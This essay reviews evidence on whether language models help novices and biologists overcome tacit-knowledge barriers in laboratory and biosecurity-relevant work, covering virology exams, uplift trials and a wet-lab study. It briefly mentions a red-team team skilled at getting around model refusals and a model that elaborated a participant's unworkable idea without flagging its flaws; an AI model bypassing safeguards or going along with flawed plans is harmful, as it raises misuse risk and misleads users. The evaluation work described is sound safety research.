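Sandbrink and Collins seem to disagree about collective know-how because they mean different things by it. Sandbrink listed "communal" tacit knowledge among the kinds that AI assistants might make less of a barrier. This is knowledge that arises when several specialisms meet, as when a bakery needs someone who understands flour and someone who understands ovens. A model trained on the literature of those fields can plausibly help there. Collins considers collective knowledge the hardest kind, but means the judgement that people absorb by belonging to a community.

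Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. It looked professional, and its author was a physics professor. The physicists' reasons for not pursuing it included never having heard of the journal and recognising a familiar type of crank argument. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements largely through conversations within closed groups of experts, which models have no access to. Beginners in any science have a similar problem, because some published methods work better than others and some of the warnings circulate only in conversation.

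Yet Collins and Thorne also name molecular biology as a field where researchers agree so closely on procedures that the work is mostly solving set puzzles. They see no reason why machines should not contribute to it. Collins told the New York Times that he was optimistic about Transfyr for much the same reason, though sceptical that it would reveal much in less settled sciences. So the kind of know-how he thinks machines handle worst may matter less for routine work in molecular biology than elsewhere. It would matter more in a weapons programme, which has to combine several kinds of work and can't discuss its problems with outside experts.

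Other know-how is specific to one team. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that colleagues often pass on unconscious habits without either noticing. A chatbot that receives only what a user types can't pick up habits this way, although one connected to cameras might pick up some.

### How the advice can go wrong

Sources often disagree because they describe work done under different conditions. If one baker recommends four hours in a hot kitchen and another recommends twelve in a cold one, both can be right. A model that recommends eight hours without accounting for temperature would be wrong for both kitchens.

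A model can also give a very common answer in place of the one that fits, which Collins and Thorne call "overshadowing". They cite an experiment in which someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive source, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent, as in the famous physics puzzle, where the cat starts out alive. In April 2025 they tried a new puzzle on 20 models. They adapted a game-show problem in which a contestant hopes to win a car and avoid a goat, but made the contestants survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models gave the usual advice for winning the car, while the ten people whose answers they counted all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. In baking, someone using rye flour might similarly get advice meant for wheat, because most bakers write about wheat.

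Models have improved a lot since then, and Collins and Thorne predicted that models would soon solve their puzzle. The test is better evidence that models have made this kind of mistake than of how often current models make it.

Beginners are poorly placed to notice such mistakes. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, observed that ChatGPT produced fabrications as fluently as sound answers, so readers can't tell them apart by tone. Sandbrink expected fabrications to disappear as developers improved their systems, but three years later they still occur. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that people without a background in a field can't judge a model's advice. But they can sometimes test the advice by following it, as when a beginner tries a longer rise and looks at the bread. Trial and error is a reasonable substitute for expertise when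 failures are cheap, quick and easy to recognise, but a poor one when they are none of these.

The user may also leave out the detail that matters. If the beginner switched flours, she may not think to say so. Olvera writes that people in an improvised laboratory would often "not know what they didn't know". A model can ask, but the list of possible questions is very long. Transfyr even tracks which batch of gloves a scientist used, in case fumes from the gloves affect the experiment.

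Even unsound advice can have an effect. Sandbrink warned that if AI assistants make a difficult feat look achievable, more people will attempt it, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds.

### Putting skill into words, or doing without it

Philosophers and sociologists disagree about what happens when a machine succeeds at something that used to take tacit knowledge. Their best-known example is a home bread-making machine, which the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi described in the 1990s. The engineers' prototype made poor bread, and a master baker could not explain what was wrong. One of the team became an apprentice and noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it. Nonaka and Takeuchi concluded that the team had made the baker's tacit knowledge explicit and built it into the machine.

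Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, baked bread with and without such a machine and found that it copies only a few of the baker's actions. The rest of its success depends on help from other people that a master baker doesn't need. They call the machine a "social prosthesis" because, like an artificial leg, it works when everything around it makes up for what it lacks. Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, similarly argues that the engineers replaced the baker's problem with one a machine could solve, much as aircraft designers gave up imitating birds.

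Language models seem both to put tacit knowledge into words and to help people manage without it. Cho and colleagues' model came close to the first when it described something that expert tutors really do. As an example of the second, an experienced baker can judge by touch when dough is ready to shape, but a model could tell a beginner to put a little of her dough in a straight-sided glass, mark the level, and shape the loaf once the dough in the glass has grown by half.

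Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that such skill can't be written down completely, and rejects Collins's view that bicycle-riding is explicable in principle. In a skilled movement, the best angle depends on the force, the force depends on the position, and so on, all changing continuously. Cheng argues that no set of separate rules can capture this, and that models succeed where hand-written rules failed because they store know-how as many interacting numbers. The argument goes too far, since physicists routinely write equations for quantities that change continuously and affect one another, and Polanyi's bicycle formula is a simple example. But Cheng also points out that a model loses some of what it has stored when it puts it into words.

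Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Even if so, a model might be unable to pass that knowledge on to a user, just as a human expert might be.

For someone who wants a single loaf, a rule that replaces the skill is as good as the skill. But the beginner with the marked glass may be lost if she buys a flour that behaves differently, or if she no longer has the model. In the customer-support study, workers who had been using the assistant still did better when it broke down than they had before they got it, which is some evidence that they had learned something and were not only copying its suggestions. Researchers could test laboratory novices by changing the materials or taking the model away and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

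## How well do models do on tests of laboratory judgement?

A laboratory trial with beginners takes weeks or months. Testing the model alone with an exam is much quicker, and several organisations have written exams about laboratory work. Every question needs an answer that an expert can write down, so these exams can cover relational know-how that nobody has published, but not manual skill.

Test-makers have tried to test for unwritten know-how in several ways. Some ask experienced scientists to write questions about their own failed experiments, with answers that are hard to find by searching. Some give the model raw results, such as a photograph of a culture dish, instead of the tidy figures in papers. Others give it a laboratory's records up to a decision and compare its choice with the laboratory's. This last method can capture some of what experts do without noticing, as the tutoring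 transcripts did for Cho and colleagues.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known exam of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. The team reviewed and edited the questions, tried them out on non-experts, and kept 322, of which 221 include an image.

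Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail and lists four to ten statements about it. A baking version might show a photo of a sliced loaf, give the flour, room temperature and timings, and list seven statements about what went wrong. An answer scores only if it includes every true statement and no false ones.

SecureBio also gave the test to 36 virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. They averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions each had answered, according to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

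The virologists' average of 22.1 per cent understates what they knew, because an answer counts only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has only a 21 per cent chance (0.8⁷) of getting all the statements right in a seven-statement question. By the same rough calculation, o3's score corresponds to judging about 89 per cent of statements correctly. The model was clearly better at the test, but the gap in knowledge was probably smaller than a doubled score suggests. The virologists were also answering questions from other people's laboratories, and some of what they lacked may have been know-how that doesn't pass easily between laboratories.

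Scores have continued to rise, though more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54 per cent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model it released in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 57.8 per cent, the highest SecureBio had seen. But Astra scored lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Bio, a SecureBio test of very rare expert knowledge, with 61.6 per cent compared with 67.6 per cent.

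### OpenAI's troubleshooting tests

OpenAI uses the virology test and three others to judge how much a model could help a novice with laboratory work, because it suspects that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended is based on common published protocols. The test-makers put a serious error into each one and describe the bad result. The model must then explain in its own words how to fix the procedure.

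OpenAI worked with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific on a multiple-choice test called Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, whose questions are meant to be obscure to outsiders. Some require tracking down a paper's author or knowing people in the field, while others should be answerable only by someone who has tried the procedure.

The material for TroubleshootingBench is less likely to be online. PhD scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, and they had to change several steps if a protocol came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing how the experiment failed.

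The table gives OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra. For three of the tests, the expert mark is the score that about one in five experts beat. For Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, it is the experts' score as a group, taking their most common answer to each question.

| Test | Questions | Expert mark | Astra, counting refusals as wrong | Astra, counting refusals as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
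| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last two columns differ because OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions that could help with misuse. A refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer, so OpenAI also reports a cautious upper limit that counts every refusal as correct.

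On Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, Astra beats the experts only if refused questions are left out. Its scores amount to 38 right answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. SecureBio's method of excluding refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, but it assumes that Astra would have done equally well on the questions it refused. That assumption becomes less reliable the more a model refuses. In a report on another model, SecureBio noted that two earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, had refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions on two of its tests.

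The multiple-choice format also makes this test weaker evidence than its name suggests. A model that guessed at random would get about 15 of the 60 questions right, and one that could rule out two of the four options on each question and guessed between the others would get about 30. TroubleshootingBench requires the model to write its own answer, so results on that test are better evidence of what a user might get from an open question.

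Astra passed the expert mark on TroubleshootingBench but not on ProtocolQA. This is surprising because ProtocolQA uses well-known procedures that probably appear many times in training data, so a model that mainly repeated its training data should have done better there. The comparison is imperfect because different experts took the two tests, 19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench, and in a group of 12 the expert mark depends on two or three people. Still, the result is some evidence that models can reason about procedures that weren't in their training data.

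OpenAI thinks that models may be close to the limit of what TroubleshootingBench and the multiple-choice test can measure, and it is considering retiring both. Even a score of 48 per cent could be near the limit, because a test can stop separating good models from better ones if its remaining questions are ambiguous or the models refuse to answer them.

### Tests that look more like a working day

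Troubleshooting questions already include a description of the problem. Scientists spend much of their time on less clearly defined work, such as reading instrument output or deciding what to try next, and three tests from 2026 cover more of that work.

OpenAI released LifeSciBench in June. It has 750 tasks, which 173 scientists with PhDs and industry experience wrote like requests to a knowledgeable colleague. About half include files, such as images, spreadsheets or genetic sequences. Each task has its own marking scheme, with an average of 25 criteria, and a model passes if it earns at least 70 per cent of the marks.

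*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, tested five models. The best, OpenAI's life sciences model GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 passed 25.7 per cent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 23.6 per cent and Grok 4.3 passed 13 per cent. There were 171 tasks that no model passed. GPT-6 Astra has come out since, so these results probably understate what the best models can do now.

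GPT-Rosalind did better by another measure, earning 57.6 per cent of the available marks on average. It earned at least half the marks on 109 tasks that it rarely or never passed. Answers to such tasks were often plausible but missed a constraint, used the wrong evidence or left a calculation unfinished. Similarly, a cake recipe with only the oven temperature wrong would earn most of the marks. An experienced baker would easily correct the temperature, but a beginner would follow the recipe as written.

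OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind's pass rate was 45.1 per cent on text-only tasks and 28.1 per cent on tasks with files or web links. On tasks that called for a numerical answer, it was 14.8 per cent. OpenAI says strict marking may partly explain this low score, because a small slip can fail an exact answer, but adds that researchers often need an answer exact enough to use directly.

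BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI published in November, tests models on routine laboratory work. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI argues that tests built on images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results, because scientists selected those images for publication. OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo made 100 tasks from real experiments, using routine laboratory images and readings. A model has to read the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

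GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7 per cent of the marks and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8 per cent, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese article about the test. That is a large improvement between two successive OpenAI models, and much larger than the few points by which Astra beat Sol on the virology test. The remaining errors are quite basic. When asked to count the bacterial colonies on a plate, Astra missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12 per cent too high. In another task it correctly identified two patterns in a set of samples but mixed up what each pattern meant, so it picked the wrong colony. A laboratory that trusted the answer could spend days growing the wrong bacteria. OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't make the model's judgement reliable in a laboratory.

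### Choosing the next experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), the hardest of the new tests, uses 20 decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The researchers gave AI agents (models that can open files and run programs on their own) the records that existed at the time of each decision, withheld the laboratory's conclusion, and marked each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. All three researchers work at Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce such tasks for others.

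GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied, meeting 40.8 and 40.5 per cent of the criteria respectively. The other three agents scored between 18 and 30 per cent. All five tended to fail the same criteria, including 182 of the 406 that none of them met.

The agents were better at reading results than at acting on them. They met 47 per cent of the criteria about identifying what something is, but only 21 per cent of those about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the thirteen criteria about which experiment should come first.

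In one task, the records showed that a drug treatment set off a strong signal in cells, but not whether the signal caused the drug's effect or merely accompanied it. Four of the five agents designed an experiment that could settle this, but ranked it second. In another task, the agents had to choose between two ways of preparing DNA for sequencing, using graphs of the fragment sizes. All five based their choice on the position of the highest peak and ignored a broad shoulder beside it, which showed that some of the DNA had not been cut properly.

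Reilly and colleagues then selected five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, directing the agent's attention to evidence it already had. Astra got all five right. They conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably use it.

This is plausible, but some of the hints revealed much of the answer. In the drug example, the added sentence told Astra to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. Most of the agents had already designed that experiment and got only the order wrong. Astra also attempted each hinted task only once.

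Whoever wrote the hints knew what the agents had overlooked. A scientist with the same insight could get the right decision out of Astra, but a novice would not know that a hint was needed. If this holds more generally, a model helps people who already have good judgement more than people who lack it, at least with deciding what to do next.

### Why models beat experts on one test and struggle on another

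Whoever writes a troubleshooting question has already noticed that the experiment failed and chosen the relevant details. The model only has to connect those details with an explanation, which suits it because it has read far more than any one virologist. In LabBench, the agents had to find the relevant details themselves among many records. Their success with the hints suggests that noticing what mattered was a large part of the difficulty.

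Images and data files add to the difficulty. Models can use pictures, since they do well on the virology test, which includes many images. But each image in that test comes with a detailed description of the experiment and a list of statements to check, which help the model find the relevant features. A model counting colonies on a plate has no such guidance.

Models may also have had less chance to learn how scientists choose experiments. Papers describe the experiments a team ran and usually include little about the ones it considered and rejected. If that is the cause, training on laboratory archives should help, and companies now have a commercial reason to collect them. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* presents another test of troubleshooting and optimisation, which the software company Benchling built from thousands of real experiments.

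However, the results differ partly because the tests were built and marked differently. The model that beat the experts at virology was compared with people who took the same test. The score of 41 per cent on LabBench comes from comparing agents with the decision one laboratory made, and a capable scientist from elsewhere might well have chosen differently. Liu and colleagues had 453 experts check that the LifeSciBench tasks were realistic, but they compared the models' answers with a marking scheme and not with answers from scientists. Scientists might also have scored well below full marks, since virologists scored 22 per cent on a test in their own field. Of the tests described here, ProtocolQA is the clearest case of a leading model falling short of human experts, and even there most of the experts scored below the standard used.

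LabBench also reworked any task that a model could solve easily. This keeps the test useful for measuring progress, but the agents were therefore scored on tasks picked for being hard, and their scores would be higher on a representative sample of a laboratory's decisions.

The low scores are therefore poor evidence that models have worse laboratory judgement than people. They do suggest that a user relying only on a model will get wrong advice fairly often on this kind of work, regardless of how many experts would also have been wrong.

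### From the answer to the bench

Most of these tests end after the model answers once. Liu and colleagues note that people normally ask follow-up questions, which could correct some of the errors. Experiments also produce new results that should change the plan, and a model may handle these worse than a fixed question.

DeepTech describes a test, AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven models ran experiments through automated equipment, mostly on harmless mixtures such as solutions that had to match a target colour. GPT-5.5 scored about 91 for finding good recipes in a simulation but about 16 with real instruments, where measurements are noisy and devices drift. In one run, the equipment began dispensing the wrong amounts of liquid partway through. Claude repeated an old recipe and detected that the result had changed, but kept combining measurements from before and after the fault. It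 recovered only in the last round.

Even if a model handled all this perfectly, a person might not be able to act on its answers. Exam questions give the model an expert's description of the problem, but a beginner in a laboratory may not notice for days that anything has gone wrong. If the model's answer is that the cells look unhealthy, the beginner has to know what healthy cells look like. Exam scores don't measure these steps or the practice needed to acquire somatic know-how.

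In 2025, o3 outscored nearly all the virologists who took SecureBio's test. In a laboratory trial with novices that same year, models often gave wrong advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues later found in the transcripts. The trial involved different tasks and several models, so the two results don't contradict each other. But anyone who had relied on the virology score alone to predict how good the novices' advice from models would be would have been too optimistic.

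## Do people plan and answer better with a model?

The most direct way to measure what a model adds is to give it to some people and not to others, then compare their work. A trial on paper or a computer is cheaper than one in a laboratory, and participants never handle anything dangerous. The first such trials, published in 2024, found little or no benefit. Trials with later models have found large benefits, but even much better plans usually contain mistakes that would ruin the work.

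### The first two trials

In the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play attackers and write a plan. Each of the twelve three-person teams worked on one of four scenarios for up to seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023.

Eight specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9, four for biology and four for practical feasibility. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, because a plan that is hopeless in one respect can't succeed on the strength of the other. A plan with 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for feasibility therefore got 2.4, below the ordinary average of 2.9.

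The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). With only four teams in the comparison group, the published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so they don't rule out a real benefit of up to about 0.8 points. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. The trial therefore measured the effect of the answers those models gave, which may have left out information they could have provided.

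Who was on the team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams, all with models. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15. The third team was skilled at getting around models' refusals and came first, but mainly because its members had read the scientific literature carefully. Its plan was also scored by fewer people, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

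OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five research tasks in a session of up to five hours, and the expert graders didn't know who had used the model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

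OpenAI also tried to measure tacit knowledge with a second scale, "completeness", which scored whether an answer included the unwritten details needed to carry out the main steps. GPT-4 users scored 0.82 points higher among the experts and 0.41 higher among the students, but again neither difference was significant. OpenAI points out that the differences could simply reflect how people take notes, since models write long, detailed answers, while someone searching the web may find the same details and not write them down. Like the written exams for models, the scale could not measure manual skill.

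In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) warned against treating either trial as conclusive. OpenAI said that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects. The two trials are reasonable evidence that 2023 models did not greatly improve people's planning, but they can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

### Novices with the models of 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested novices with much stronger models, including OpenAI's o3, on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having several models and only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with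 only the internet had to avoid the AI summaries in search results.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17 per cent, between three and four times the roughly 5 per cent of novices without them. The paper reports that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Although the gain is large, novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

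On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models, above the virologists' average of about 22 per cent. On a similar test about human pathogens, models raised the novices' score from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent, compared with 31.0 per cent for experts. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5 per cent and novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts worked without models, so the results don't show that a novice with a model could match an expert who also uses one.

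Models helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology problem, where the novices scored 58.2 per cent without models and 53.4 per cent with them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the key paper, so nobody had to find it. If so, much of a model's value on such tasks comes from finding the right source. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

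Refusals were less of an obstacle than they had been for the RAND teams. About 90 per cent of the participants who used models gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards, perhaps partly because they were answering test questions rather than openly planning an attack.

### Why the models did better alone

On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who had models to help them. It got 49.2 per cent on the molecular biology test, almost twice the novices' 25.3. On LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test about research tasks, it got 60.5 per cent and the novices got 42.2. o3 had scored 43.8 per cent in SecureBio's original virology test, while novices with access to o3 scored 27.7 per cent.

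This is a problem of elicitation, or how much of a model's ability its user draws out. A novice who copied o3's answers to six in ten virology questions and did the rest with the internet alone would be expected to score about 28 per cent (0.6 × 43.8 + 0.4 × 5.1), very close to what the novices got. In reality, the novices probably fell short of o3 for a mix of reasons. They could choose among several models, some weaker than o3, and they may have left out details when they passed a question on.

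The novices may also have distrusted good answers. About 83 per cent tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. People who can't judge an answer may replace a right one with a wrong one when they check it. Even when the novices said they were completely certain of their own work, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time with models and 35 per cent without.

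The same models could therefore have given a more skilful user a larger gain than Zhang and colleagues measured. A novice who copied everything from the best model would have done better on most of the tests. But that novice would not have needed to learn any biology, and the trial didn't test what people could do once the models were gone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their results support the claim about expertise for work done on a computer. The support for the claim about tacit knowledge is much weaker, because an experiment, unlike a test, can't be done just by copying answers, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how far the gains carry over to a laboratory.

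The one clear exception to the pattern was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. However, the novices could also search the web, while the models alone answered from a single prompt. A few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

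### Trials with trained biologists

Few AI companies have published trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven companies, listed a trial only for Anthropic and did not count OpenAI's from the year before. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups could use only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gains in that trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

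Anthropic has also repeated a harder trial with successive models. In it, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. The marking scheme lists 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The results below come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

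| Model the biologists used | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.8 (5.6 in later cards) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

Protocols written with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, had roughly half as many critical failures as those written with Opus 4, but the best one still had two. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had a day less. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between planning and execution, because experts find the procedure hard to carry out.

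The different time limits also make the uplift ratios hard to compare. Biologists with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those with only the internet, and those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. The ratio rose only slightly, but the second internet-only group had twice as long and did better than the first. The ratios imply that Opus 4 raised scores from about 0.27 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Opus 4.5 raised them from about 0.34 to 0.67, so the gain in points grew by almost half.

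Anthropic also changed its threshold for a worrying result. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important sign. In the Opus 4.6 card, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8. Mythos Preview's users then averaged 4.3, which would have counted as worrying under the old threshold but not under the new one. The lower threshold is defensible, since a single critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure. But a reader told only that the model didn't reach the threshold wouldn't know how much the biologists' results had improved.

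In the same trial, Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the protocol on its own five times. These versions averaged 4.0 critical failures, about as many as the 12 biologists had with the model's help. The biologists had PhDs but, like Zhang's novices, added nothing measurable to the model's own work, though a trial with groups this small could easily have missed a modest contribution.

Tasks that call for new ideas also produced large gains but flawed plans. In a trial for the Opus 4.6 card, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs spent up to 20 hours designing new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the expert markers did not generally consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. When ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write disaster scenarios, the markers found technical gaps in even the best plans. They also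 noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without pointing out its flaws.

### Can a generalist catch up with a specialist?

For the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from an imaginary plant disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a partner who was skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours, and the markers estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

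Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that reading but is weak evidence for it. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five by luck. No team worked without the model, so nobody knows how big the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Each biologist also had an expert partner to help get the most out of the model, unlike Zhang's novices.

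In September 2026, Anthropic reported a repeat of the exercise using Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the markers could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists were still better at spotting details. For instance, they noticed that several of the plant's resistance genes acted on connected pathways, which created a trade-off that the model had not pointed out. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

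*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic relied mostly on such exercises with people when it concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5 but called it a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". An exercise with five teams is enough to show what kinds of mistakes people make with a model, but without an internet-only group it can't show how much the model helps.

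### Do beginners or trained people gain more?

Trained people might gain more because they ask better questions. A baker can ask a model why a wet rye dough collapsed after a long, cold rise, while a beginner just asks why her bread is bad. Trained people are also better able to catch errors. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans. Scientists on Anthropic's staff found that they needed subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful answers. In chemistry, Mythos 5 also gave more help to users with more expertise, although non-experts still did better with it than with the internet alone.

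On the other hand, beginners have more to learn from a model than experts, who already know much of what it has to offer. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the most skilled workers gained least. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that people may think so partly because they don't notice mistakes outside their own field.

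Neither OpenAI's 2024 trial nor the RAND trial settles whether models help trained people more than untrained people. In OpenAI's trial, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by only 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so the difference may be due to the version. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended. In the RAND trial, the two least experienced teams used a model and produced some of the worst plans, but no equally inexperienced team worked without one, so their plans might have been even worse without it.

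Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how much people improve with how well they do in the end. Suppose a plan has to score 80 out of 100 to work, and a model raises a beginner's score from 10 to 50 and a trained biologist's from 65 to 85. The beginner gains twice as much, but only the biologist's plan works. The novices in Zhang's study improved a great deal but still got most answers wrong. The biologists in Anthropic's study got further on a harder task, but their protocols would still have failed.

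Models made the novices three to four times as accurate and roughly doubled the biologists' scores, but these gains can't be compared directly because the tasks, models and marking schemes were all different. None of these trials ran a fair comparison, which would give novices and trained biologists the same harmless task and the same model, with an internet-only group for each.

The distinction between gaining from a model and succeeding at a task also helps reconcile Anthropic's statements. In the tests of Mythos 5, five three-person teams without specialist expertise reported moderate to high help with most stages of a plan, but every plan still had critical gaps. The teams found the model least helpful with acquisition and production, the stages that include most of the laboratory work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for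 general use, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". That warning can be true despite the gaps in the teams' plans, because someone who already has most of the necessary skills may need help with only one or two stages.

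## Do beginners do better at the laboratory bench with a model?

Two research teams have published trials in which beginners did real laboratory work, some with language models and some with only the internet. One trial had ten participants and the other had 153. In both, the people with models tended to get further, but neither trial produced good evidence that models help beginners finish a whole task. In the larger trial, slightly fewer people finished with models than without.

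### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Ethan Romero-Severson and three colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab, where people handle physical samples. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Everyone got the same routine three-day exercise, in which bacteria take up a piece of added DNA and produce a harmless protein. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and each person could try twice.

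On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. A chemical analysis then found the intended protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without. Participants had most of their trouble on the second day, when they had to pick out and grow the right bacteria. Everyone who got past that day also completed the third.

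These numbers are too small to show whether ChatGPT helped. If it made no difference, its users would still get a first-attempt lead at least this large about 26 per cent of the time by chance, and a final lead at least this large about half the time. With five people in each group, one group has to beat the other by at least four people for that probability to fall below 5 per cent, the usual cutoff. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes with the wording of a question to ChatGPT, so the totals don't show what either group could have done without the experts.

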